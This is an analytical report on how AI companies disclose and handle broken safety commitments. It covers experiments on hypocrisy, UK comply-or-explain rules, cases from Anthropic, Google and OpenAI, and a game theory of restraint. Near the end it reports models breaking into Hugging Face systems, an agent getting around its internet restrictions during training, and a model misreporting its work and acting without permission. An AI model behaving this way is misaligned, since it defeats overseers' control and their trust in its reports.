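### When admitting a fault helps

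Many AI companies promise to be careful and also tell governments and rivals what careful companies should do, which exposes them to charges of hypocrisy if they fall short. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of bad behaviour falsely signals that they behave well themselves.

In one of their five studies, 451 people read stories such as one about Becky, whose friend mentions that someone they know downloads music illegally. Depending on the version, Becky calls this wrong (the hypocrite), says she doesn't do it (the direct liar), or makes no comment. In every version, she then downloads music illegally herself. People rated hypocrites about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than direct liars, and liars a little over half a standard deviation lower than people who had made no comment. A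 later replication with 338 people also found that both hypocrites and liars were rated lower than those who made no comment. It found no reliable gap between hypocrites and liars, but it was too small to detect a gap of the original size.

Admitting the behaviour made a large difference. In another of the studies, characters condemned a kind of behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* reports that people judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not have this effect. A company that admits to a late safety report should therefore not expect forgiveness for weak security it hasn't mentioned.

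Timing probably matters too. The honest hypocrites admitted their behaviour without first being exposed. A company that admits a shortfall only after a journalist has found it has left the false signal uncorrected until then.

Huppert and colleagues (2023) studied people who admit that a moral rule has exceptions, for example that lying is sometimes acceptable. According to a summary by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, hypocrisy is socially damaging, but admitting to this kind of nuance is even more so. If the same holds for companies, one that writes sensible exceptions into a safety commitment may look worse than one that makes an absolute promise and later breaks it.

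These two findings are compatible because honest hypocrites admit that they fail to meet a standard they still hold, whereas people who take the nuanced view lower the standard. A company might therefore do better to say "we should have done this and have not" than "this is not always necessary", provided the first statement is true. But nobody in these studies was judging a company, and people may expect a written policy to contain exceptions that would sound evasive coming from a friend.

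### Leaders who change course for a reason

Political scientists have studied a closer parallel to an open withdrawal, in which a president publicly commits to one course and then takes another. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reports an online survey experiment with 2,226 people in the summer of 2014. Everyone read about a country invading its neighbour. In the scenario, the US president either threatened to send troops or said the United States would stay out, and then either kept to that position or reversed it.

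Some of those who read about a reversal also learned that the president had received new information about US interests and that military experts agreed with the change. The table shows the share of each group that approved of how the president handled the situation.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
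| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who reversed a threat without giving a reason lost 22 points compared with one who had always said the country would stay out. A president who broke a promise to stay out lost 12 points. When the reason was new information, the penalty for breaking the promise nearly disappeared, and the penalty for reversing the threat became a gain of 14 points.

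The gain may not be reliable. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), whose method Levy and colleagues borrowed, found 39% approval for a president who backed down after receiving new information and 33% for one who had never made a threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude only that a good reason greatly reduces the penalty for backing down. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that a stated justification also reduced this penalty for two real presidents, Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

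Researchers disagree about why people punish leaders who back down. Levy and colleagues found that worries about whether others would believe future US promises mattered most, and that doubts about the president's competence mattered less. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports another survey experiment and argues nearly the reverse. It attributes a 28% drop in approval to apparent incompetence and argues that earlier studies mistook this for a dislike of inconsistency. People who hear only that a leader backed down have to guess why, and many guess that the leader misjudged the situation.

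On either account, a company does better if it explains what changed. But participants learned of the president's new information from the scenario itself, so they had little reason to doubt it. An AI company has to persuade people that its reason is real, and critics have disputed Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The benefit of citing new evidence will therefore probably depend on whether others can check it.

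Promises not to act may also be easier to abandon than promises to act. Participants were more likely to assume that the president had new information when the president broke a promise to stay out. They may also have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". If people read a promise not to train a dangerous model in the same way, a company could break it with less damage to its reputation than the wording suggests. But war is a very different subject, and this part of the comparison is speculative.

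### Whether anyone finds out

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure participants knew about the broken promise. Outside the laboratory, someone has to remember the original commitment, compare it with what the company did and tell others. This required anonymous sources in the case of OpenAI's pledge of computing power, and patient list-keeping for the safety frameworks promised at Seoul.

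The chance of discovery affects whether a company loses less public trust by admitting a shortfall or by hiding it. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would lose 10 points of trust by admitting the shortfall, 40 if it hid the shortfall and was exposed, and none if it hid the shortfall and was not. Hiding it would then lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 25%. A company that cared only about its reputation would admit that it hadn't published promised reports, because anyone can look for them, but keep quiet about weak internal security.

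Companies therefore have the least reputational reason to keep the promises that outsiders find hardest to check, and some of those matter most for safety. If inspections or protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure to 50%, a company that hid its shortfall would lose 20 points on average, twice as many as it would lose by admitting it.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

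The public, staff, regulators and rivals learn different things about a company and want different things from it, so no single experiment is a good model for all of them.

The presidential survey is the closest match for the general public, but its participants were younger and better educated than the US population, and each had just read a short story centred on the reversal. Most people have never heard of the AI commitments, so their reaction to a breach is probably much weaker, at least until an accident puts the broken promise in the news.

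Employees are more like the players in the trust game, because they deal with the company repeatedly and can see much of what it does next. An apology from management may mean little to a security engineer who can tell whether the promised budget has arrived. Broken promises at work are common. Kim and colleagues cite a 1994 survey by Robinson and Rousseau in which 55% of respondents said their employer had violated a psychological contract, meaning an obligation they believed the employer had towards them. Schweitzer and colleagues warn that a breach may do more damage in an established relationship than it did between strangers in their game.

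Regulators resemble the students who saw the official ruling on the accountant, because a regulator with the power to demand documents can often establish whether a company broke its commitment and when it knew. That makes a false denial much riskier. But regulators also have to decide whether to write new rules, and none of these experiments measured that decision. Rivals probably care less about the company's character than about what it is now free to do, so trust ratings are a poor guide to their behaviour.

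Judging a company also differs from judging a person, because a company can dismiss the executive responsible or set up an oversight committee. Kim and colleagues noted that such responses still needed testing. Later experiments on organisations have given mixed results on whether an apology is the best response to a failure of integrity. The stakes in the game were also lower, as a participant who trusted the wrong partner lost at most a few dollars. Misplaced trust in an AI company's safeguards could lead to deaths.

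In these experiments, people react better to a shortfall if the company admits it before others discover it and has a believable reason. That probably holds for AI developers too, though the sizes of the effects probably differ. The experiments don't show when a company deserves to be trusted, and a company could use them to find the wording that loses it the least support while it still doesn't build the safeguard it promised.

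None of them isolates the effect of partly keeping a safety promise either. To test this, researchers could describe an AI company that promised ten security measures and vary how many it completed, whether it or a reporter revealed the shortfall, and what reason it gave. They should also include a company that promised only eight measures and completed them all. Comparing its ratings with those of a company that completed eight out of ten would separate people's dislike of the broken promise from their dislike of the weaker protection. Repeating the experiment with AI company staff and government officials would show whether they react as the public does.

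## Telling the public about a shortfall

In the experiments, companies fared better when they admitted a shortfall early and gave a believable reason. People who relied on the promise also need to learn from the company's notice what protection they still have. AI companies have no standard form for such a notice, but British listed companies do, because for over thirty years they have had to explain publicly where they depart from a corporate governance code.

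### The UK's "comply or explain" rule

The UK Corporate Governance Code contains broad principles and more specific provisions, such as one on appointing an independent chair. A company may depart from a provision, but the UK Listing Rules require it to disclose the departure and give its reasons, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) explains. Shareholders then judge whether the reasons are good enough.

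The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that publishes the code, describes a good explanation in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026). The company should write clearly, name the provision it is not following, give the background, justify what it is doing instead, describe any risks and how it is reducing them, and say whether and when it will comply. The FRC objects to phrases such as "except as set out below, the Board has complied" when readers must then search the whole annual report for the exception.

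Many companies explain themselves badly. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that they often used standard explanations. Their 2005 working paper reports that average compliance with the eight provisions they examined rose from 77% to 91%, but that companies gave no explanation for 17% of their departures. Of every ten departures, roughly two had no explanation, six had one without specific facts that someone could check, and two had one with such facts.

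One of the specific explanations came from BBA, which said in 1998 that it had not named a senior independent director because three new non-executive directors had joined within a year and the board needed time to settle. Anyone could check those facts, and the reason would expire once the board had settled. Reuters said in 1999 only that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", a claim that nobody could disprove.

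Most companies that departed from the code gave the same explanation each year until they complied. Shareholders seldom pressed them for a better one. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions with a poor explanation or none, and shareholders apparently didn't object until it began issuing profit warnings in 2004.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that 25 of the 100 companies it covered disclosed a departure from the code, down from 73 in the 2022 review. Compliance has probably improved, since a provision on executive pensions that used to produce many departures now produces only three. But the FRC has also caught several companies claiming full compliance when they had departed from the code, so concealment could explain some of the fall.

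The 2025 review praises many explanations and includes a model one for a late outside evaluation of a board's performance. The company says that the evaluation was due in 2021, explains that changes to the board kept delaying it, describes the internal evaluations it did instead, and says when it will decide what to do next. This explanation is clear and honest, but the evaluation is still years late, and a company can explain a delay this well every year without ever holding the evaluation.

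The FRC also considers a clear explanation "just as valid as compliance", but AI companies can't treat their own explanations this way. The FRC's code lets companies choose between complying and explaining, whereas a company that has promised outright to do something has given up that choice. Explaining a broken promise informs people but does not make up for breaking it. An AI company's notice therefore needs some things the FRC does not ask for, including the original promise and the name or role of whoever decided not to keep it in full.

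### What to put in the notice

| Part | What the company should write |
|---|---|
| Original words | The exact text of the commitment, its date, and where to find that version |
| What the company did | Each duty it met, with dates |
| What it did not do | Each duty it missed, in plain terms |
| Cause | The obstacle, when the company first knew of it, and whether more time or money would have removed it |
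| Added risk | Who could come to harm, and how, compared with full compliance |
| Approval | Who accepted the shortfall, and whether anyone responsible for safety objected |
| Interim measures | What protects people in the meantime |
| Date | When the company will comply in full or, if it can't say, when it will review the matter |
| Withdrawal | What would lead the company to drop the commitment altogether |

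The company should use the title or first sentence of its announcement to say which duty it missed, because many people will read no further. The added risk is the hardest part to write, since the company may have no reliable estimate and benefits from a low one. Even without a number, it should at least describe how the harm could happen. For example, "A thief with one employee's password could copy the model" is more informative than "the risk is minimal".

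If the shortfall concerns security, the company can announce that it has not met its commitment and say when it expects to, but give the list of weak points only to a government body or an external reviewer. It should tell the public that it has withheld details and who has received them.

### When to publish it

A company should publish a notice as soon as it expects to miss a commitment. If a safety report due in July will be late, a customer who learns this in May can postpone a purchase they might already have made by August. If the commitment concerns a model's release, the company should publish the notice before the release.

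If the company does not yet know the cause of a shortfall, it can first publish the commitment's original wording, what it failed to do and the interim measures, then add the rest by a stated date. Minor lapses that affected no decision can wait for a regular report, as long as the company set the report's date in advance and can't time it to avoid attention. In either case, the notice should include the date when the company discovered the problem, so that outsiders can see how long it waited to disclose it.

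### How three AI companies explained themselves

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic reported on its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests. It also admitted that some tests may have slightly understated what its models could do, because staff had not used standard techniques such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic said that these problems posed minimal risk and that it had used the three days to improve the tests.

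Anthropic deserves credit for looking for its own lapses and publishing them. The announcement links to a longer account but doesn't itself say when the lapses happened or which models they affected. It also gives the late tests as much prominence as the weak ones, although weak tests matter more because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic reassured readers that its methods still showed its models to be well short of the danger thresholds, but the strength of those methods was part of what was in doubt.

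Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. It advertised for a head of responsible scaling and doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing. The longer interval had other justifications, but it also made another missed deadline less likely even if testing got no faster. The regular risk reports that Anthropic has promised since February 2026 are a more substantial improvement.

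In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations. At Seoul, it promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) and coverage in TIME describe much of what happened.

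| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", calling it its most intelligent, with no safety report |
| By 3 April | Google has opened the model to all its free users |
| 2 April | Google says that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | A Google product head says there is no report yet because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, its name for a system card, 22 days after release |
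| 28 April | Google adds 17 pages with the results of specific tests but doesn't name the outside testers |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | About 60 UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments |

Google denied breaking any promise. Its best defence is that the promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline for publishing the report after a release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also scheduled one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family became generally available. But people need a safety report to decide whether and how to use a model, and hundreds of millions already had access to this one, so the fairest verdict is that Google reported late.

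In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the parliamentarians rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, set a timetable for future reports, and state who tested each model and when. In reply, Google said its testers had included the UK AI Security Institute. It named three others to TIME five months after the release, and said the institute had received the model only after the public did.

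Google's later conduct has been mixed. In May 2025 it said in a post on Gemini 2.5 that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations before releasing Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode. In February 2026 it released a much more capable version of Deep Think. When asked for new risk evaluations, it said that its evaluations of an older model applied, and later said it had done additional ones. A week after the release, it published a model card for a new model on which Deep Think had apparently been running all along, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

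OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said the next day that it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) points out that in 2023 OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. But OpenAI probably didn't break its White House promise, because that covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

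But OpenAI had departed from a practice people had come to expect, and its explanation did not mention the risk. Kahn and Nolan (2025) note in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model it had judged to pose some risks, though not enough to prevent release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were also low enough for release. CyberScoop reported that the security firm SplxAI found in its own tests that the new model was three times as likely as its predecessor to allow deliberate misuse.

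On 14 May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published a web page of safety results that covered the model. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) quotes the company calling these "a subset" of its results. OpenAI promised to update the page periodically, a commitment that system cards don't include, but it chooses which results to show.

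### How to recognise a misleading notice

A company may present a broken promise as an update. Anthropic described its 2024 lapses well into an announcement about its improved policy, under the heading "Learning from experience". One reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, wished the company had presented the weaker rules more as an apology. Readers can check for this kind of framing by looking for a sentence admitting that the company did not do what it had promised. Such announcements often lack one, but Anthropic's included it, so its framing was fairly mild.

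A company can also report only the duties it met. When the parliamentarians complained about late reports and unnamed testers, Google replied that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks". That may be true, but it doesn't answer a complaint about disclosure. To find a possible shortfall, a reader can compare the company's statement with the original promise and note which duties it leaves out.

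The admission may also be hard to find. OpenAI says in the introduction to its February 2026 safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that it is "activating associated safeguards". It acknowledges on page 29 that these safeguards may not appear to meet the standard in its own framework.

OpenAI defended itself in that case by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous", which two outside critics disputed. Companies often reinterpret a term after failing to meet a commitment. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule did not apply to models designed for coding. Readers can check a claim like this against the definition in a version published before the dispute. Sometimes the company is right, as OpenAI probably was about GPT-4.1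 and the White House text.

Companies can also announce a weaker commitment in the same week as a new product. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework between releasing GPT-4.1 on a Monday and two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, that Wednesday. It stopped treating persuasion as a risk to assess before release, and said it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Kahn and Nolan report that some experts praised OpenAI's openness. The timing may have been a coincidence, since the company releases products often, but a separate notice with a clear title, published a few weeks from any launch, would have avoided suspicion about it.

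### One shortfall, written up twice

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented AI company, has promised that an outside laboratory will finish testing each frontier model for biological weapons risks before release. It is about to release a model called Tern 4 with a third of the testing unfinished. It could publish this on the day of the launch:

> Tern 4, our most capable model yet, is available today. It has undergone rigorous safety testing, including by independent experts. We are moving to a more flexible schedule for external assessments and will share further results later. We remain committed to the highest standards of safety.

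Or it could publish this a week earlier:

> Tern 4 will go on sale on 3 March 2027, before outside testing is complete. On 12 May 2026 we promised: "Before we release a frontier model, an outside laboratory will finish testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and we will publish a summary." We will not keep this promise in full for Tern 4. Northgate Laboratory has finished two of its three sets of tests and found no serious concern, and we have published its summary of both. It has not finished the third, which measures whether the model can guide a beginner through a long laboratory procedure. We gave Northgate the model 16 days late because we were still changing it, and we have known since 10 February that the tests would overrun. We could have delayed the sale, but on 17 February our chief executive decided not to, for commercial reasons and against the advice of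 our head of safety. If Tern 4 has this ability, a customer could misuse it before we find out. Our own tests found no sign of it, but they are easier than Northgate's, and we cannot estimate the risk reliably. Until Northgate finishes, we will sell Tern 4 only to 40 existing business customers and will block questions about laboratory procedures. Northgate expects to finish by 31 March, and we will publish its summary within two days. If it finds the ability, or has not finished by 14 April, we will take Tern 4 off sale. The promise still applies to our next model. We would withdraw the promise only if no qualified laboratory would do the tests, and we would publish our reasons 60 days beforehand.

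Every sentence in the poor version may be true, and independent experts did test the model. But a reader would probably think that Larkfield had kept its promise, and would not notice that "a more flexible schedule" might end the promise for every future model too.

The good version lets a customer decide to wait until April, and lets a biologist argue that blocking questions about laboratory procedures is not enough. Anyone can check on 14 April whether Larkfield did what it said. The good version also makes the company look worse, because the company admits that it could have complied and chose not to.

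A good notice about a shortfall doesn't justify the decision that caused it. Full compliance would have delayed Larkfield by about four weeks, so it should probably have waited. It might well have done so if the chief executive had needed to draft the paragraph about commercial reasons before making the decision, which is a good reason to write the notice first.

### Whether candour punishes honest companies

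A company that publishes a notice like Larkfield's invites criticism that a silent rival avoids. In *From principles to prosperity*, an article from the Institute of Directors (a British business body), a former investment manager likewise writes that a company departing from any of the UK code's 41 provisions risks angering shareholders and the media, "so why bother?"

Critics don't always pursue the worst offender. When parliamentarians wrote to Google in August 2025, xAI had published no safety report at all for Grok 4, which it had released in July. The director of PauseAI UK, which organised the letter, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was close by (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London).

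The British share data are more encouraging. Arcot and colleagues found that companies that departed from the code but gave specific reasons earned investors about the same returns as companies that complied. Together, the two groups outperformed companies with vague or missing explanations by more than 12% a year, after adjusting for company size and for how highly the market valued their assets. Candour may not have raised the returns, since well-run companies probably explain themselves better, and the researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

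Staying silent about a shortfall also has risks. SplxAI published test results for GPT-4.1 when OpenAI had published none, which it could do because the model was on sale. But outsiders can't test a company's internal security, so the objection is largely right for promises of that kind.

The remedy is for people to stop treating silence as compliance. Suppose six of ten companies have fallen short and two of those six admit it. Of the eight silent companies, four have also fallen short, so anyone who assumes that a silent company kept its promises will be wrong half the time.

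Companies could agree to publish a statement on the same date each year that lists every commitment and whether they kept it. A company hiding a shortfall would then have to admit it or make a false statement, which can carry legal risk. The UK Listing Rules work in roughly this way. Some companies still falsely claim compliance, so someone would also need to check the statements.

Customers, journalists and the groups that grade AI companies can treat a missing statement at least as severely as an admitted shortfall, and judge a shortfall more harshly if the company hid it. The UK's Financial Reporting Council tells investors that a well-reasoned departure from its corporate governance code is not a governance failure, but that is too generous for a broken safety promise. A company also shouldn't keep getting credit for the same admission. If it republishes last year's notice with a new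 date, people should treat the commitment as withdrawn.

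## How one company's conduct changes what others do

When a company admits a shortfall or withdraws a promise, its rivals learn what it now allows itself to do and whether staff, customers or governments punished it. If the rivals then relax their own safeguards, the decision reduces safety more than its effect on the company's own models would suggest.

### How a retreat becomes a precedent

A developer may hold back a risky model partly because it expects its rivals to do the same. Once one rival says it won't, the developer has less reason to wait, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

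A retreat also changes what people in the industry regard as normal. An executive defending a weak safeguard to the board can point to a respected competitor that does no more. A retreat therefore probably does more harm when the company is known for safety than when it has a poor record.

When a company falls short of a commitment, its stated reason strongly affects whether others follow. If it misses a deadline because its testing laboratory closed, its rivals can't use the same excuse. But if it says it can't hold back while others go ahead, every developer can say the same and cite the company's retreat as proof. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it withdrew its promise to pause.

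When regulators judge what a rule could require, they look at what companies already do. If a safety-minded developer says it can't keep a promise unless others do too, a legislator may conclude that the requirement is unrealistic and favour weaker rules, or that only a law binding everyone would work and favour stronger ones.

### When a shared restraint holds

A simple repeated game shows when companies will keep to a shared restraint. Suppose several companies wait for outside tests to finish before releasing a model. In any period, one company could release early for a one-time gain of *b*. If the others notice, they stop waiting too, and in every later period the company loses *v*, the value it got from everyone's restraint.

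Let *p* be the chance that the others notice, and let δ be the weight the company puts on the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.8, a loss next period matters 80% as much as the same loss now, and a loss two periods away matters 64% as much. The later losses add up to δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* and so on, which equals δ*v*/(1 − δ). The company suffers them only if the others notice, so it keeps to the restraint if

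*b* ≤ *p*δ*v*/(1 − δ).

The table shows the largest gain a company would resist when *v* is 1.

| Chance that others notice (*p*) | Weight on the next period (δ) | Largest gain resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 9 |

With δ at 0.8, a company would resist a gain of 3 from breaking its commitment only if it thought there was at least a 75% chance that the others would notice. A gain of 5 would tempt it even if they were certain to notice.

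As with public trust, promises to publish reports should therefore last longer than promises about internal security. Restraint is also harder to sustain if executives expect one company to gain a lasting lead soon, because they then care less about later periods. This is equivalent to a lower δ.

The model assumes that the others never return to restraint, which is harsh if they can make mistakes. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period, restraint would collapse after 20 periods on average even if every company kept to it. If the others instead retaliated for three periods and then returned to restraint, the company would lose only about 1.95 from a proven breach, too little to deter a gain of 2.

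Retaliation of this kind also harms the public, because rivals punish an unsafe release with unsafe releases of their own. A penalty from customers, staff or the law would be better. If a company that is caught must also pay a fine *f*, it keeps to the restraint when *b* ≤ *p*(*f* + δ*v*/(1 − δ)). With δ at 0.8, a fine of 1 would deter a gain of 5 if others always noticed, but the fine would have to be 6 if they noticed only half the time.

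### Whether companies would rather hold back

The repeated game assumes that a company always gains in the short run by breaking the restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself too. These invented payoffs to one company show the difference.

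| What the company does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Races (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |
| Races (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, the company needs confidence that its rival will hold back more than it needs a threat of punishment. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back if *q* is at least two thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with several rivals. Suppose there are four, and all of them must hold back. If each independently does so with probability 90%, the chance that they all do is just under 66%. That is slightly below two thirds, so the company would race, even though it would prefer that everyone held back and each rival is likely to do so.

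If AI companies are playing an assurance game, an inspector who reports truthfully on every company could solve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the reports would help only if a breach also led to a large enough penalty.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a growing need to slow down but can't risk doing it alone. Many of their employees say they want restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "absurd", given the stakes, to race ahead regardless of the consequences, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

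These statements sound like an assurance game, but they don't settle which game the companies are in. In both games, a company that plans to race does better if its rival holds back, so it too has a reason to call for restraint. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms; neither had promised to go first.

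Companies' actual conduct is better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026 without any agreement, which neither game would predict for a company that expected its rivals to race. Some restraint evidently benefits the company that exercises it. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

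Which game applies probably depends on the promise. A company has its own reasons to secure its research systems, whatever its rivals do. The assurance game plausibly describes a delay of a few weeks among developers whose leaders fear losing control of AI. An indefinite halt looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that continued might gain an irreversible lead. Companies also disagree about the danger, and one that sees little danger has little reason to value a rival's restraint. The Future of Life Institute reports that the leaders of Mistral, a French developer, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

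### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest evidence that several companies have retreated. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

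| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Plans for existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

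The reviewers found that four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had both made some of their duties depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also backtracked. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

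The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add safeguards. The institute also can't verify what companies tell it, and it didn't try to grade their protection of model weights because they disclose so little. The finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades, since anyone can compare old and new versions of a framework.

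Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Companies wrote down more of their procedures but weakened the promise that could burden them most.

Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place after withdrawing its promise to pause. It may have earned credit for other things, and it might have scored higher had it kept the promise. But a rival looking at the overall grades would see no obvious penalty for withdrawing a similar promise. In the repeated game, everyone noticed the withdrawal, yet the company seems to have lost little by it, at least in this ranking.

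The Index may still encourage some companies to do better. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that few companies had shown interest in answering its survey at first, but that it was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an obvious incentive to say so, and 2026 was the first year xAI did not respond.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

Over the same summer, OpenAI held back work several times without waiting for its rivals.

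| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Uses of its most capable models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Its models had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems during a test |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks |
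| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training had got around its internet restrictions |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authority |

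The delay on 7 August is the clearest case of a company acting on a threshold it had written in advance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded one evening that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and announced new restrictions the next day.

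Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold while it worked out further safeguards, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. It had confirmed the rating by 3 September, so waiting for confirmation could have meant almost four more weeks of work under weaker controls.

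It is less clear how far the threshold explains the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI might have paused after such an embarrassing incident even without a framework.

The restrictions delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with selected organisations, and promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days. It kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI said its safeguards had to stop malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The if-then commitment worked roughly as intended, though OpenAI judged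 for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns unrelated to the "Critical" rating. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI made the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products.

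Holding the model back was probably a commercial sacrifice for OpenAI, since it was better than its predecessors at long tasks and at writing. But customers also dislike software that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold it back. The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes abandon a nearly finished model, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and only outsiders had reason to fear.

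The September training stop is harder to explain as quality control, because the problem mattered whether or not the models involved were on sale. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after the agent reached a public chatbot, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted work on its most capable models.

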